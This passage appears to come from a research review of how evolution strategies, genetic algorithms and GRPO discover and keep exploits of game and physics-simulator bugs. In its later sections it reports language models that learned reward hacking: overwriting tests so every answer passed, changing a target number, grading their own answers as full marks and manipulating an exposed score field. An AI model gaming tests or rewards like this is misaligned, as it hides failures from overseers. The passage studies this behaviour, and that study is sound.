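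Ending episodes at the first death rules out the trick in Road Runner, which depends on a real death. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a similar use of this rule in Go-Explore, a method for games with rare rewards. One version of the agent learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, when a bug in the emulator library stops the player from advancing to the next level. Ending that version's episodes at the first death avoided the bug.

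The Freiburg limit of 25,000 steps is about 28 minutes of play, close to the 30 minutes that was common in reinforcement learning. Some researchers use five minutes instead. A shorter cap reduces how many points an agent can gain from the bug, but doesn't make the bug harder to trigger, since it appears at the end of the first round. At the Freiburg policy's rate of scoring, five minutes would yield at most about 175,000 points. That is still many times an ordinary score, so an agent that exploits the bug would stand out.

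Caps also make published scores hard to compare. Toromanoff and colleagues think a PPO score of 2,311,815 on Atlantis is almost certainly an error, because an agent couldn't score that much in 30 minutes. They recommend removing the cap and ending a game only after five minutes without reward, which wouldn't interrupt a loop that keeps producing reward.

Removing the cap exposed other bugs. Battle Zone sometimes froze, and even 20 hours of random actions earned nothing and didn't end the game. In Asterix, Defender and Video Pinball, the emulator gave a reward of minus one million when the score passed a million. The Go-Explore developers found and patched the same fault in Montezuma's Revenge. Reinforcement-learning agents had triggered these bugs without exploiting them, because there was nothing to gain. If Q\*bert also has the rollover fault, an uncapped agent using the blinking platforms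 would soon trigger it. Without reward clipping, the penalty would cancel almost everything the agent had earned, so it would be less likely to keep using the platform exploit.

Playing more frames means finishing more rounds, which gives an agent more chances to trigger the bug. QR-DQN trained for 200 million frames. The early Freiburg snapshots were taken after as many as a billion, and none of those policies was using the blinking platforms regularly. Extra play can also help an agent even if the number of training updates stays the same. When Toromanoff and colleagues collected about 1.2 billion frames instead of 200 million, with the same number of training batches, their agent's score on Space Invaders rose from 7,385 to 24,183. If a comparison of optimisers doesn't match the number of frames, it may mostly measure how much each one played.

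**Sticky actions** make the emulator sometimes ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one, usually with a probability of 25%. This prevents agents from doing well by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Salimans and Chen found that sticky actions cut their agent's average score on Montezuma's Revenge from 74,500 to 10,000, whereas random waits at the start of the game lowered it only slightly. Collecting the same bonus repeatedly doesn't need exact timing, and the loops in Bank Heist and the other four games still appeared with sticky actions, which Toromanoff and colleagues used in all their experiments.

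The blinking-platforms bug probably depends on exact timing, since the Freiburg policy usually missed it when only the initial wait changed. If triggering it takes ten changes of direction, each on exactly the right frame, then with sticky actions all ten would happen on time in only about 6% of attempts. That would make the bug much harder for any training method to retain. Sticky actions might also make the bug slightly easier to find, particularly for a policy with no randomness of its own, because the same network would finish the first round in many more different ways.

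## Noise in parameters and noise in actions as ways to reach a bug

Suppose triggering a bug takes ten particular moves in a row, and the current policy gives each of them a probability of 0.1. With action noise, the policy samples each move separately, so an attempt succeeds with probability $0.1^{10}$, or once in ten billion. A training run of 200 million Atari frames, at four frames per action, contains 50 million actions. Even if each action started a new attempt, the run would have about a 0.5% chance of triggering the bug.

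Parameter noise is drawn once per episode, and all ten moves depend on that draw. Suppose again that each move, taken alone, appears in a tenth of the noisy networks. If the ten moves are all "left", and a single change to the weights can make the network favor "left" everywhere, then one network in ten performs the whole sequence. If the moves depend on different weights and occur independently, the probability is again one in ten billion. It is zero if every change that produces the third move rules out the seventh. So parameter noise has an advantage only if some nearby weights encode the whole sequence.

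The calculation also assumes that the probabilities stay at 0.1. A policy that gives each move a probability of 0.5 completes the sequence once in 1,024 attempts, and at 0.9 it succeeds 35% of the time. Training can raise the probabilities to these levels before the bug has yielded any reward, provided the moves also earn ordinary reward. If ChildOfCv's theory about the blinking platforms in Q\*bert is right, triggering that bug mostly takes competent play.

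### Parameter noise inside ordinary reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies and policy gradients differ in their optimiser as well as their noise. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) kept the reinforcement-learning algorithm and changed only the noise. They ran episodes with perturbed networks and used those episodes to train the unperturbed network. They adjusted the size of the perturbation so that it changed the policy's behaviour about as much as the usual action noise would.

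Plappert and colleagues' simplest test is a chain of states. The agent starts near the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001, while the far right end gives a reward of 1. DQN with random actions fails completely once the chain is moderately long, but DQN with parameter noise keeps solving it. However, the best policy here is to go right in every state, which is the most favourable case for parameter noise in the example above. Plappert and colleagues warn that parameter noise would probably help less if the right action differed from state to state.

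They also tried simulated control tasks that give no reward until the agent has made real progress. With DDPG, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, only agents with parameter noise learned to swing up a pole on a cart or drive a car up a hill. Those with action noise never reached a rewarded state. In a third task, a running robot reached the reward but failed to learn from it, and in a fourth, every version failed. With TRPO, a policy-gradient method, parameter noise made learning more consistent on tasks of this kind.

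Noise can help a learner abandon an odd behaviour as well as reach one. In HalfCheetah, one of the ordinary tasks, a two-legged robot learns to run. The training runs with action noise settled on flipping the robot onto its back and wiggling forward. The runs with parameter noise began the same way but then found a better behaviour.

The benefit was smaller on Atari. Plappert and colleagues trained DQN on 21 games for 40 million frames, with three runs of each version. Parameter noise helped most in games that reward consistent behaviour, such as Enduro and Freeway, and did about as well as action noise in most others. Neither version scored any points in Montezuma's Revenge. The median scores on Q\*bert were 7,525 with parameter noise and 7,625 without, so the typical run had learned to clear a round and wasn't using the scoring bug. One of the three runs of either version could still have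 used the bug without this showing in the median.

Plappert and colleagues also report that DQN with parameter noise outperformed OpenAI ES on 15 of the 21 games, using a twenty-fifth of the frames, though their table of scores shows 13 wins and two ties. DQN with ordinary action noise has 12 wins and two ties against the same ES results, so nearly all of the advantage over ES comes from DQN rather than from parameter noise.

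### Random networks that play Frostbite

The most striking evidence for parameter noise is a policy that Such and colleagues found by random search in Frostbite. In this game, the player builds an igloo by jumping up and down rows of moving ice, and earns a large reward for entering the finished igloo. The policy, an untrained network, built the igloo in a series of 17 actions, went straight in, and then repeated this on a harder level. It scored 3,620 after less than an hour of search, while DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training.

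With three equally likely choices at each step, a given series of 17 actions would come up once in about 130 million attempts. That overstates the difficulty, because many different series would build an igloo. Such and colleagues also tested the network from 200 different starts, and its median score was 3,170, so it was not just replaying one lucky series of actions.

They suggest that networks with random weights explore well because they behave consistently. A network makes the same choice whenever it sees the same state, and changing its internal features can push its choices in many states the same way, such as toward always going up. This consistency suits Frostbite, which involves repeated vertical jumps.

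However, OpenAI ES also uses parameter noise, and it scored only 370 on Frostbite. Random search draws each network independently, so its candidates differ far more from one another than the offspring of an evolution strategy do. The Frostbite result is therefore stronger evidence for trying a wide range of networks than for adding noise to a policy that training has already shaped.

### When theory favours action noise

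Vemula and colleagues' sample bounds for parameter noise depend on the number of weights, and their bounds for action noise depend on the number of action dimensions and the episode length. A companion paper, *Exploration in Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2020), reduces this to the rule of thumb that action noise is preferable when the task requires more parameters than the number of action dimensions multiplied by the episode length.

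Handwritten digit recognition is an extreme case that favours action noise. Vemula and colleagues treated it as a one-step game with a reward for naming the right digit. With a network of 21,840 weights, REINFORCE easily beat a random search over the weights. Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, favours parameter noise. It has six action dimensions and episodes of about 1,000 steps, so action noise searches about 6,000 dimensions, whereas the simple linear policies that do well there have only 17 inputs.

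When Vemula and colleagues varied the episode length on two robot tasks, action noise worked better in short episodes and parameter noise in longer ones. The rule predicts the crossover only approximately. On a control problem with 100 state variables, it predicts that parameter noise will pull ahead at around 100 steps, but this happened only at 160.

By this rule, action noise should have been the better choice for Q\*bert, because the Freiburg policies had about 1.7 million weights and made at most 25,000 choices per episode. The rule may count too many weights, since many may not matter to the task, but the count would have to be almost 70 times too high for parameter noise to be the better choice.

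The bounds give the number of samples needed to reach a point where small changes to the policy barely alter the average score, not the number needed to find a bug. A policy that plays Q\*bert well and has never triggered the bug may already be at such a point. The proofs also assume that the average score changes smoothly with the weights, with a limit on how steep the change can be. If only a tiny region of weights triggers a bug, and the bug adds a huge number of points, that limit becomes so high that the bounds are too loose to be useful.

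### Different weights and different behaviour

An evolution strategy may test thousands of networks per iteration, but they are all noisy copies of one policy, and many may play almost identically. Adding more noise doesn't reliably fix this. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too much noise can produce degenerate policies. On Atari, perturbed policies tend to press a single button throughout the game unless the network uses a particular kind of normalisation.

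*Novelty search* rewards different behaviour directly. The researcher chooses a description $b(\pi)$ of what a policy does, such as where a robot ends up, and the algorithm keeps an archive $A$ of past descriptions. A policy's novelty is its average distance from the $k$ most similar entries:

$$N(\theta, A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left\lVert b(\pi_\theta) - b(\pi_j) \right\rVert .$$

Pure novelty search ignores the task's reward. *Quality-diversity* methods look for policies that are both novel and high-scoring.

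Conti and colleagues added these ideas to OpenAI ES in three variants. NS-ES replaces the score in the update with novelty. NSR-ES gives novelty and reward equal weight. NSRA-ES starts with reward alone, shifts weight toward novelty when the score stops improving, and shifts it back when the score rises again. Each variant trains several separate policies that share one archive.

Conti and colleagues tested the variants on a simulated humanoid that earns reward for moving forward. A small three-sided enclosure in front of it traps it if it walks straight ahead. Plain ES got stuck in all ten runs, with a median reward of 5.3. The medians were 16.5 for NS-ES, 31.2 for NSR-ES and 37.1 for NSRA-ES. Plain ES had just as much parameter noise, so the noise can't explain the escape. Either the reward for novelty or the use of five separate policies could explain it, but they say they did not separate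 the two effects.

A maze experiment by Such and colleagues does separate them. A robot earns reward for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal, which leads it into dead ends. Their genetic algorithm, OpenAI ES, DQN and the policy-gradient method A2C all failed to reach the goal. The same genetic algorithm reached it when selecting for novelty. On this problem, the methods failed because they followed the reward, regardless of whether they used evolution or reinforcement learning.

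Novelty has a cost when there is no trap. On open ground, plain ES reached a median of about 8,100 and NS-ES about 6,000. Frostbite, which appears in all three sets of experiments, shows how uneven the effects are:

| Method | Source of variety | Frames | Frostbite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Action noise | 1 billion | 191 |
| DQN, as reported by Such and colleagues | Action noise | 200 million | 797 |
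| DQN, as trained by Plappert and colleagues | Action noise | 40 million | 250 |
| The same DQN with parameter noise | Parameter noise | 40 million | 1,310 |
| OpenAI ES | Parameter noise | 1 billion | 370 |
| Random search | New random networks | 1 billion | 1,164 |
| Genetic algorithm | Parameter noise, several parents | 1 billion | 4,536 |
| NS-ES | Parameter noise and novelty alone | About 2 billion | 250 |
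| NSR-ES | Parameter noise, novelty and reward | About 2 billion | 2,979 |
| NSRA-ES | Parameter noise, adjustable novelty | About 2 billion | 3,785 |

The testing procedures differ, so only large gaps between scores mean much. Frostbite is one of the games where parameter noise looks best, but even there its scores range from 250 to 4,536, depending on the rest of the algorithm. The genetic algorithm scores highest, with no reward for novelty.

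Novelty search should be good at finding bugs that its policies can play well enough to reach, because a glitch often puts a game into a state that normal play never produces. On Atari, Conti and colleagues described behaviour by the contents of the console's memory at every step, and a round of Q\*bert that never ends would be very unusual by that measure. But the median Q\*bert scores of all four versions they tested were between 1,075 and 1,400, well short of the roughly 3,600 points for clearing the first round. DQN scored about 11,000 with a tenth of the frames. If a bug takes competent play to reach, the better player may well trigger it first, even if it explores very little.

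### What policy gradients can borrow

None of these sources of variety is unique to evolutionary search. Plappert and colleagues added parameter noise to a policy-gradient method, and Conti and colleagues expect that adding novelty search to one would be fairly straightforward. So when a policy-gradient run misses a bug, the reason may be the exploration method its developers chose, the use of policy gradients, or both.

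The more common remedies differ in how much they help with a long sequence. An *entropy bonus* is an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. It stops a policy from abandoning a move it may need later. But with ten possible actions, a perfectly even spread gives each a probability of 0.1, so the chance of the ten-move sequence is back to one in ten billion.

Running many copies of the game in parallel, as A3C and IMPALA do, gives more attempts at roughly the same odds, since the copies share a policy. Separate learners with different starting weights are more useful because each can develop its own style of play. If one run had a 2% chance of finding a bug, a hundred independent runs would have an 87% chance that at least one did. Conti and colleagues also note that a single network tends to forget old skills as it learns new ones. They imagine a maze with four corridors,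 where one requires swimming and another climbing. A group of agents can include a specialist for each corridor, while a single agent has to keep relearning the skills it needs.

Researchers have recently begun adding parameter noise to GRPO, the usual policy-gradient method for language models. A language model's actions are its tokens, the short pieces of text it produces one at a time. The standard way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, point out that this never changes how the tokens rank by probability. A change to the weights can change that ranking. Raising the temperature also makes bad tokens more likely along with the useful ones.

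Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, hold one perturbation of the parameters fixed while the model writes a whole answer, then update the unperturbed model. Because the perturbed model wrote the answer, they correct for the difference between the probabilities the two models give it. Their method solved more maths problems than plain GRPO when the model had many attempts at each problem (up to 256), which is the setting that matters most for rare behaviour.

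Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared ways of using the noise. Their best version draws four perturbed models and takes four answers from each, so GRPO compares answers from different models. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, it raised the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models from 43.0% to 44.0% and from 45.4% to 46.9%. With a single perturbed model per step, one of the two did slightly worse than plain GRPO. An entropy bonus lowered both averages. The gains are modest, and neither group looked for exploits, but the results show that the variety of the networks matters in GRPO too, as well as the presence of noise.

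### Strategies that a language model rarely samples

If a model almost never produces a certain answer, GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce. Many researchers have therefore argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model's existing solutions more frequent. On that view, a model would find only the bugs it already occasionally exploits.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, using a small model whose entire training they controlled. They taught it to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then used GRPO to train it to reduce a string to a target letter. The reward depended on the final letter and the format. On the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

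Before GRPO, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. After GRPO, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into a single valid step. These combined steps started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered the original rules by about iteration 12,500.

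The model overcame the unfavourable odds by practising on easier problems. It could solve most of its training problems with rules it already knew, and this practice made the pieces of harder solutions more likely, so it didn't have to produce a complete hard solution by chance. In the ten-move example, this corresponds to the probability of each move rising above 0.1 before the model needs the full sequence.

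However, the model had to start with the pieces of these shortcuts. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept a similar share of simplifying steps in the initial training but showed the model fewer of them in succession, the shortcuts did not develop in the same way. A test of Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits found a similar limit. After GRPO training, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that the starting model rarely solved in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required. But it did not use another shortcut, which had a different structure, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have worked.

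The string task also had a loophole, because the reward didn't check the intermediate steps. A false step that happened to lead to the target letter would earn full reward. GRPO produced few of these steps. A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its own successful answers, produced many more because it copied whatever false steps those answers contained. GRPO also learns from failures, and makes a kind of step more common only if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures. This protects against false steps that rarely work, but wouldn't protect against a loophole that works every time.

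Experiments on coding tasks suggest that the starting model affects which exploit a run finds. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, by changing the target number in its solution file to one it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family started cheating only after preparatory fine-tuning, and then overwrote the test so that every answer passed. The larger model cheated in up to about 96% of its answers, compared with 60% for the smaller model.

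*SimHack* (2026) reports that a higher rate of cheating before training did not necessarily lead to an earlier outbreak in its coding experiments, and that the same starting model could develop very differently under different training settings.

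## What each method does with a rare lucky episode

When an episode triggers a bug for the first time, it produces one unusually high score. Whether the agent learns to repeat the exploit depends on how the next few updates use that score.

### The update after a first success

An elitist genetic algorithm copies the lucky network unchanged into the next generation. In the version that Such and colleagues ran on Atari, the top ten networks first play 30 more games each, and the lucky network is copied only if it does best. That is fairly easy with a bug worth as many points as the blinking platforms in Q\*bert. One hit worth 970,000 points adds about 32,000 to a 30-game average, which is more than most reinforcement-learning agents score in total. A network that triggers the bug in only 5% of its games has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30. Once copied, the network stays in the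 population and produces mutated children until another network does better in the replays.

Canonical ES mixes the lucky network with 49 others. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give the offspring ranked $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}(\ln 50.5 - \ln j)} .$$

For the top offspring, the numerator is 3.92 and the denominator is 47.6, so its weight is about 8.2%. The second gets 6.8% and the tenth gets 3.4%. The formula doesn't use the score, so the top offspring gets 8.2% whether it scored 20,000 or a million.

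An update of this kind doesn't move the centre very close to the lucky network. In a network with 1.7 million weights, separate draws of noise are almost equal in length and almost at right angles to each other. The distance from the new centre to the lucky network, as a fraction of the old distance, is therefore about

$$\sqrt{(1-w_1)^2 + \sum_{j=2}^{50} w_j^2} \approx 0.93 .$$

If many nearby networks can trigger the bug, the next batch may contain more hits, and the exploit can take over quickly. Five hits in one iteration get 31% of the weight, and fifty hits (6.3% of the 798 offspring) get all of it. But if the bug can only be triggered by a network almost identical to the one that found it, the run has probably lost the exploit.

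A single success has less influence in OpenAI ES than in canonical ES. In canonical ES, the lucky network's contribution is 43% as long as the whole step. In OpenAI ES, if the lucky network's mirror image has an average rank, the pair's contribution is about 6% as long as the whole gradient estimate.

GRPO works with answers, not networks. If one answer in a group of 30 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is $1/30$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{29}/30$. The advantage of the successful answer is

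$$\frac{1 - 1/30}{\sqrt{29}/30} = \sqrt{29} \approx 5.4 ,$$

and each failure gets about −0.19. No answer in a group of 30 can have a higher advantage than this. Making the success worth a million points would change nothing, because the standard deviation would grow by the same factor.

The update then raises the probability of the exact tokens in that answer. GRPO usually keeps PPO's limit on each round of updates, which removes any further gain from raising a token's probability by more than about 20%. If an exploit takes ten moves, each with a probability of 0.5, raising each probability by 20% would increase the chance of the whole sequence from one in 1,024 to one in 165.

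The size of the score matters in plain REINFORCE if the developers neither clip nor normalise the rewards. An episode worth 970,000 points would then dominate a batch of episodes worth 5,000 each. An evolution strategy that used raw scores would have the same problem. Both families offer ways to scale the scores, so the effect of a huge payoff depends on how the developers scale them.

### From one success to a habit

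An exploit that occurs in one answer in a thousand will appear in about 3% of groups of 30. If the first hit doubles its rate, the next group still has only a 6% chance of containing another. Early growth is therefore mostly luck, but each hit improves the odds of the next. The simulations in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* show the same "rich-get-richer effects", in which later learning favours a high-reward action that the learner has already tried. If two ways of completing a task earn the same reward, training can also exaggerate whichever one the learner used more at the start. This often applies to exploits in coding tasks, because a cheat that passes every test earns as much as an honest solution.

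The push from a GRPO update also changes as the exploit spreads. If the exploit is a single yes-or-no choice, and $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group use it and earn the reward, the push on its log-odds is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With one success in 30, this factor is 0.18, more than a third of its maximum of 0.5, which it reaches when half the answers succeed. It falls to zero when all of them succeed, so GRPO no longer strengthens the exploit, but nothing in the reward weakens it either.

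*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how reward-seeking spreads, where reward-seeking means that a model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In it, the share of episodes with this pattern grows if they earn more reward than the others, much as a successful type spreads in the replicator equations of evolutionary biology. Each way of doing the task also improves faster the more often the model uses it.

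The same reasoning suggests that a clumsy exploit is at a disadvantage because it earns little at first and the policy rarely practises it. It can still become the dominant behaviour if it improves fast enough. An exploit that pays well from the first attempt, like the blinking platforms, doesn't need the practice. But the model in *Physics of RL* is untested, and the paper calls several of its assumptions unrealistic.

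In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a formal framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and test it on several training pipelines. *Physics of RL* suggests that the variety of training is one influence. In its toy model, adding more varied environments makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, provided that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers well between environments.

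A run that divides its episodes evenly among 50 games has a fiftieth as many chances to trigger the Q\*bert bug as a run of the same length on Q\*bert alone, and the trick is useless in the other 49 games. So this hypothesis is more relevant to whether a run develops a general habit of looking for flaws than to whether it keeps one accidental discovery.

Early luck may help explain why similar GRPO runs can produce very different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small language model 60 times and let it grade its own answers from 0 to 9. Every run used the same prompts in the same order and one of two ways of asking for the grade. The trained models' personas varied widely, and one model began declaring its own answer complete and worth full marks.

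Each run used a prompt only once, so a lucky answer could affect later training only by changing how the model answered other prompts. Zhong calls this a toy project. It is an extreme case because the grader changed along with the model, so small differences could have built up in the grades as well as in the answers.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts such as manipulating an exposed score field. Some shortcuts became harder to remove once training had established them. In some cases the model's normal performance score held steady or rose while the shortcut spread, so a developer watching only that score would have had no warning.

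### The average score of a cloud

For an evolution strategy to keep an exploit, the exploit has to keep working when noise changes the weights. Lehman and colleagues express this as a difference in what the methods maximise. Ordinary gradient ascent tries to raise $F(\theta)$, the score of one set of weights. OpenAI ES tries to raise the average score of a whole cloud of them:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right].$$

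(With ranks in place of scores, this is only approximately true.) For a smooth score and fairly small noise, the average is close to

$$J(\theta) \approx F(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial \theta_i^2} .$$

At a sharp peak the second derivatives are large and negative, so the cloud's average is well below the peak. A broad, lower hill can have a higher average. Qiu and colleagues cite this averaging as one reason their language models exploited the reward less.

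Suppose an exploit works only if each of $d$ parameters is within 0.01 of a target value, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the cloud is centred exactly on the target, each parameter falls within the limit only 8% of the time, so an offspring succeeds with probability $0.08^d$.

| Parameters that must be exact | Chance that an offspring succeeds | Expected successes among 798 offspring |
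|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 64 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.4 |
| 10 | About 1 in $10^{11}$ | 0.000000008 |

Canonical ES can keep an exploit that requires one exact parameter, because the successes fill all 50 parent places. If the exploit requires two, the five successes get 31% of the weight, but the other 45 parents randomly shift each parameter by about 0.013, which is more than the exploit allows. If it requires ten, a thousand iterations would almost certainly produce no successes.

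The centre would score perfectly in this example, but the update doesn't use its score. The Freiburg researchers tested the centre only to track progress, so they could have seen it use such an exploit while the algorithm was moving away from that exploit.

Narrower noise would keep the exploit but make it much harder to find. In the case with one exact parameter, suppose the centre starts 0.1 away from the target. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 5% of offspring succeed. With a standard deviation of 0.002, the target is 50 standard deviations away and none succeed. Once the centre is on the target, though, almost all offspring succeed with the narrower noise.

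OpenAI ES can't switch from wide to narrow noise during a run, because the noise scale $\sigma$ is fixed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues initially gave canonical ES the standard procedure for adapting $\sigma$, but dropped it because $\sigma$ hardly changed over the few thousand updates their runs had time for.

The other methods can avoid this trade-off. A genetic algorithm with elitism keeps the successful network even if most of its children fail. If the mutations are small, many of the children succeed too. Lehman and colleagues used mutations of size 0.00224 in a genetic algorithm on a simulated robot. With mutations of that size and a parent somewhere inside the target range, about 39% of the children would still meet all ten conditions.

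Policy-gradient training can reduce the noise in a policy's actions. As training pushes the probability of a useful move toward 1, the policy randomly chooses other moves less often.

The calculation in the toy example applies to a particular bug only if small changes to the weights break the exploit. An exploit can require exact timing on the screen without requiring exact weights, since many different networks may press the same buttons at the same moments.

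### Where wide noise helps and where it fails

Lehman and colleagues compared OpenAI ES with *finite differences*, a method that estimates the slope of the score by changing each parameter slightly in turn. They used artificial landscapes with only two parameters, so the path of each search is easy to plot.

| Landscape | ES with wide noise | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| Donut: a hill with a zero-score hole at the summit | Settles in the middle of the hole | Stops at the edge of the hole |
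| Narrowing Path: a ridge that gets narrower as the score rises | Stalls partway | Follows the whole ridge |
| Fleeting Peaks: small peaks on the way to the highest region | Passes over them and reaches the highest region | Sticks on the first peak |
| Gradient Gap: a flat, zero-score strip across a slope | Crosses the strip | Stops at the strip |

In the Donut landscape, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16 and the centre is in the hole, most offspring land on the high ring around it, so their average score is high even though the centre scores nothing. At 0.04, the cloud of offspring shifts so that it mostly avoids the hole, and at 0.002 it sits against the edge, much as finite differences does.

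Researchers usually save and test the centre at the end of training, so most networks in a run could in principle use an exploit that the final policy never uses.

The Narrowing Path is the closest of the four to the toy example. At a standard deviation of 0.12, the search stops where too much of the cloud would fall off the ridge, and it gets further as the noise shrinks. Wide-noise ES would similarly miss a bug at the narrow end, even though the score rises all the way to it.

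On Fleeting Peaks, the search does better with wide noise, because small, narrow peaks then add so little to the average that the search passes over them. If those peaks are exploits, wide noise protects against them, but the highest region could just as well be a bigger exploit. With medium noise (0.048), the centre moves from peak to peak and gets stuck on the last one.

The Gradient Gap landscape resembles a bug that lies beyond a stretch of useless behaviour. When ES samples offspring with a standard deviation of 0.18, the spread is wide enough for some to land on the far side, and their scores move the centre of the search across. Finite differences can also cross with enough momentum, which keeps the search moving in its earlier direction. To test whether the two methods crossed for the same reason, Lehman and colleagues built a control landscape with nothing worthwhile beyond the edge.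 There, momentum carried finite differences into the zero-score region, while ES with wide noise stayed where it was. ES crosses only if it has sampled something better on the other side. The researchers note that a genetic algorithm's population could also cross this way.

As $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero, every network in the cloud becomes nearly identical to the centre, and ES behaves like ordinary gradient following. Researchers disagree about how small the noise has to be. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, point out that a network's total displacement is much larger than $\sigma$. With $n$ weights, it is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ and varies very little between offspring. The offspring of a large network therefore all lie close to the surface of a sphere, far from the centre, rather than scattered throughout the cloud as they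 would be in two dimensions.

Raisbeck and colleagues prove that the directions ES and finite differences follow become the same as $n$ grows. However, their version of finite differences uses perturbations as large as those of ES, so the shared direction matches the ordinary gradient at the centre only if $\sigma$ is small, as they acknowledge. They suspect that ES works in practice because it approximates that gradient, and they doubt that it would work as well with noise too large for the approximation to hold.

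### Changed weights and changed starting conditions

Lehman and colleagues also trained a network of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They used OpenAI ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, and took policies from each that scored about 6,000, the usual threshold for a competent walk. The noise was 0.02 for ES but only 0.00224 for the genetic algorithm, because larger mutations too rarely preserved or improved its networks.

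To measure how well a policy withstood changes to its weights, the researchers made 1,000 perturbed copies of it and ran each one 100 times. They divided the copies' median score by the original's score, so a result of 0.5 means the typical copy did half as well. Across ten trained policies per method, the ES policies were significantly more robust than the others. The TRPO policies came second and the genetic algorithm's came last, even when the perturbations were only as large as the algorithm's own mutations.

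This is evidence against Raisbeck and colleagues' suspicion, at least for this robot. If noise of 0.02 were small enough that ES just followed the ordinary gradient, the TRPO policies should have withstood it about as well as the ES policies did.

The genetic algorithm's weak result is consistent with how it keeps high scorers. A network it copies unchanged can survive for many generations even if almost any mutation would ruin it. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution tends to favour more robust solutions when mutation rates are high and no top scorers are copied unchanged. They couldn't explain why TRPO, which never perturbs its weights, beat the genetic algorithm. They measured ordinary walking, so the ranking may not hold for exploits.

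A policy that withstands changes to its weights may still fail when the environment changes, and vice versa. The genetic algorithm's selected walkers coped well with the simulator's randomness, each averaging about 6,000 over 100 fresh episodes, but they failed when their weights changed. The Q\*bert policy that used the blinking platforms usually missed the bug when only the initial wait differed.

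Nobody has reported how well that policy withstands changes to its weights. Canonical ES keeps no exact copy of any offspring, so the exploit probably survived because many perturbed versions of the network could also trigger it, unless the run ended soon after the exploit first appeared. Lehman and colleagues had left open whether robustness to weight changes also brings robustness to noise in the environment. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that, on some games, even their best policies were not robust to environment noise.

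Canonical ES tolerates unreliable exploits because its update uses only the highest-scoring offspring as parents. If all 798 offspring triggered the bug as often as the final policy did, about 213 would succeed in each iteration. That is over four times the number of parents, so the offspring that failed would not affect the update.

OpenAI ES could instead move away from the same exploit. Suppose half the offspring always score 8,000. The other half trigger the bug in 27% of their games, scoring 970,000 in those games and 6,000 in the rest. These networks average about 266,000 points, so a method that follows the average raw score would favour them. But they score below the steady networks in 73% of their games. On OpenAI ES's scale from 0 to 1, their average rank is about 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the steady networks. OpenAI ES would therefore favour the steady networks, while canonical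 ES would select as parents only networks that had just triggered the bug.

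## Physics simulator bugs exploited by evolved and trained creatures

Most of the famous stories about evolution exploiting bugs come from simulated physics, not video games. Someone evolves a robot or an imaginary animal in a simulator that contains a mistake, and the highest scorer turns out to depend on that mistake. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of these stories from the researchers who saw them happen. It also includes the Q\*bert exploits, but its physics cases go back to the early 1990s.

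### Faults in the simulated physics

Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, along with the networks that moved them, to swim, walk and jump. The first version of his simulator calculated their motion in small time steps using the Euler method, which assumes that each part's velocity and acceleration stay constant until the next step. The method works well for ordinary movement, but its errors build up when parts move quickly. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very fast, and the errors added enough energy to send them through the water at impossible speeds.

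A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows why fast twitching pays. In reality its energy never changes. With the Euler method and a time step of $\Delta t$, each step multiplies the energy by

$$1 + (2\pi f\,\Delta t)^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the number of bounces per second. If the time step is a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% more energy every second. One that bounces ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 50. A swimmer is more complicated because its joints add energy and the water removes it, but fast movements would still produce by far the largest errors. Sims later switched to a more accurate method that shortened its steps when the estimated error grew.

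The jumping creatures used a different bug, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

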